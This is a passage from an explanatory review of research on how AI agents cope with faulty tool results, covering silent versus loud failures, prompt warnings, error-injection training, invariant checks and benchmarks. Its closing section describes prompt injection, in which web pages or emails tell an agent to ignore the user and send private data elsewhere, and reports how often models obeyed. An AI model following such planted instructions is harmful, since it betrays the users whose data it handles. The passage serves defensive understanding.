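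| Fault | Model treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Returned value altered | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The first three faults were loud failures, and the models reacted to 91.3% of them. They reacted to each of the three at almost the same rate, even though a timeout calls for a retry, a renamed parameter for a new call and a missing tool for a new plan. The altered values were silent failures. The software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, but kept the format intact. The models did not react to about four in ten of these.

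The 26.8% in the first row matters for interpreting the others. Models reported a problem in over a quarter of the cases where the tool had worked, so some of their reactions to altered values probably had nothing to do with the alteration. If such reactions are equally common in all runs and independent of the fault, the alteration itself triggered a reaction in

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

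of cases. The same calculation gives 88% for loud failures.

However, some altered values were probably impossible to recognize. A share price that is 30% too high can look normal, while a fuel level above the tank's capacity is a contradiction. The study doesn't separate these cases, so it doesn't show how many of the detectable errors the models missed.

The reasoning models handled faults no better than the ordinary models. In 450 matched pairs of runs, they treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3, whose reasoning version reacted to 67.5% of faults, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary version.

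These differences may partly reflect how the models write. Another language model judged each reaction from what the tested model wrote next, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. The higher rate of changed actions would fit this explanation. Three pairs are also too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models.

### Reading the recovery figures

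Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run of the same model on the same task. This avoids penalizing a model for tasks it could never do. But language models choose their words partly at random, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three other models.

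The recovery rate after an altered value was 60.4%, only about 3 points below the rate with no fault, so the altered value explains few of the roughly four in ten runs that failed. The missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Many of ToolBench's APIs disappeared in the same way.

The high recovery rate after altered values can also give a false impression of safety. The software changed what the tool returned, but not the underlying files and accounts. If a user asks for an account balance and the model repeats a false figure, the run can count as recovered because the account is still in the right state, even though the user got a wrong answer.

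Models recovered more often from a given type of fault when they noticed it, partly because of differences between the models. Across all fault types, they recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. These rates were so close because altered values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least harmful to the final state.

### Why a warning helped in one experiment and not in the other

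Kraishan also added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect on how often they reacted to altered values (60.6% without the line, 59.6% with it). In the calculator experiment, by contrast, a short warning had raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81%.

One possible explanation is that Kraishan only asked for a check, while Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool could be wrong. But that warning also failed to help with the object detector, so the task probably matters more. A model can redo a short calculation and compare the answers. In the middle of a longer task, it often has no independent way to find the right value. It also has to keep track of its plan, which Kraishan suggests as an explanation.

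In the calculator test, the strongest models gained least from a warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a newer model, but it had plenty of room to improve on altered values, so a warning might still help it.

A larger test shows that warnings can work in long tasks. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds. The fault is either loud or silent, and either temporary, so that a retry works, or permanent. The warning in the prompt is much more detailed than in the earlier experiments. It tells the model to check whether the data makes sense, mentions that other tools may do the same job, and instructs it to stop and report the failure if nothing works. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the nine models completed:

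| Model | Warning | No fault | Loud, temporary | Loud, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| | Yes | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| | Yes | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | No | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| | Yes | – | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

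The warning greatly helped Claude and Gemini with silent failures but did almost nothing for MiniMax. Many of ToolMaze's silent failures are easier to recognize than Kraishan's because they involve missing fields, off-topic replies or impossible values, such as a negative stock count. A warning is probably most useful when the result contains evidence of the error or the model can work out the right answer by itself.

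Even with the warning, models recovered from silent failures much less often than from loud ones. Recovery means that the model retried successfully, used another route or stopped when the task had become impossible. Averaged over all nine models, the recovery rate for temporary faults was 81.4% for loud failures and 27.7% for silent ones. For permanent faults, it was 38.1% for loud failures and 17.6% for silent ones.

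Recovery from tool faults seems to improve only slowly with model size. Among the six openly available models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. These estimates are rough because the models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

### Training on injected errors

ToolLLM trained its model only on successful solutions. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) instead used roughly 50,000 training examples, about 80% of which contained a failure. It added failures such as timeouts, rejected passwords and malformed replies to ToolBench tasks, then had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries. During use, the software also compares each error with about 55 stored examples and supplies the recovery for the closest match.

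The recovery rate of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, rose from 23.75% to 89.86% (89.68% in the paper's main table). Training accounts for only part of this gain, since the rate fell to 61.4% without the bank of examples. A version trained on ToolBench's successful solutions recovered from 32.76% of failures, which supports the concern about learning only from tools that work. A different system, which checked each call and could look up recovery actions, reached 76.34%.

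In this experiment, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so an independent test with real tools would be more convincing. Also, most of the injected failures were explicit errors, which the software can look up in the example bank. When a calculator wrongly returns 0.59, there is no error to look up.

Models can recover from many explicit tool errors without special training. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or processing an order. At a moderate fault rate, ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors. Agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

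Gupta also concluded that rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, did more damage than timeouts. The pass rate was 93.75% with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts, a difference of only four runs, with 80 runs for each fault. Incomplete data could also lower the pass rate, but it did not count as an error in the recovery figures, so those figures don't show how the agents handled silent failures.

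### Withholding a result that fails a check

A model may use a wrong result even after software has detected the problem. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked models how many of 400 records met two or three conditions. A faulty service returned a plausible but usually wrong count every time. Nothing in the reply revealed the error, so their software, SilentGuard, sent extra queries to test a rule that any correct service must satisfy:

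N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose that 120 samples come from tumors and that 90 of these passed a quality check. A working service returns 90 for the tumor samples that passed and 30 for those that didn't, and these add up to 120. A service that ignores the quality condition returns 120 for both queries. Software can detect this fault without having the right answer to either query, because the two counts add up to 240 instead of 120.

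The researchers then compared ways of using this information. These are averages for seven openly available models:

| Protection | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Checklist in the prompt | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| Warning that the result failed the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Same warning, with permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
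| SilentGuard withholds the result | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Most models reported the count even after a warning that it had failed a test. Explicitly allowing them to give no answer made a large difference, although the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Giving this permission in a prompt without evidence of a fault had almost no effect. ToolMaze's warning also allowed the model to stop and report a failure, which may be one reason it worked.

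Newer models had the same weakness. Without protection, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs. A warning reduced the rate to 11.3% for one version, Sol, but the other two stayed above 50%, and all three became less accurate on tasks without faults. Withholding the result kept the rate of wrong answers at or below 1.4%.

This protection mainly replaces wrong answers with no answer. For the seven open models, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses any fault that leaves the sums consistent. On six new types of fault, tested without a language model, the software reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

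Simpler methods work for some faults. On ToolMaze's silent failures, models that called every tool twice and used the second result completed 43.7% of tasks, compared with 36.0% with SilentGuard, because many of the faults were temporary. Repeating calls does not help with permanent faults and can duplicate a payment or booking. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) instead attaches a warning to suspicious results. Dip and colleagues report that it uses rules learned from normal responses. In their counting test, it left 72.2% of answers wrong because a wrong count seldom breaks such a rule.

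Silent failures are common in real services too. Dip and colleagues found at least one kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When the documentation contained one wrong filter name, the seven open models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs on nine of these APIs. Rejecting any parameter missing from the API's published list cut this to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the model sees an error and can correct its call.

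### Hostile instructions in tool results

A tool can also return text that someone wrote to manipulate the model. For example, a web page or an email may contain an instruction to ignore the user's request and send private data elsewhere. The tool has worked correctly, so a check for false values won't necessarily reveal a problem. The model may follow the instruction because the tool's result enters the same input as the user's request. In ToolOrchestra's 2025 test with adversarial instructions, Orchestrator, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed them in roughly a third to a half of the examples, though such figures depend heavily on the attacks used. Zhu and colleagues left such attacks for future work, and SilentGuard's count check can't detect a service whose false answers are consistent. Dip and colleagues also cite designs in which software outside the model restricts the actions it can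 take, which can reduce the damage even when the model follows a hostile instruction.
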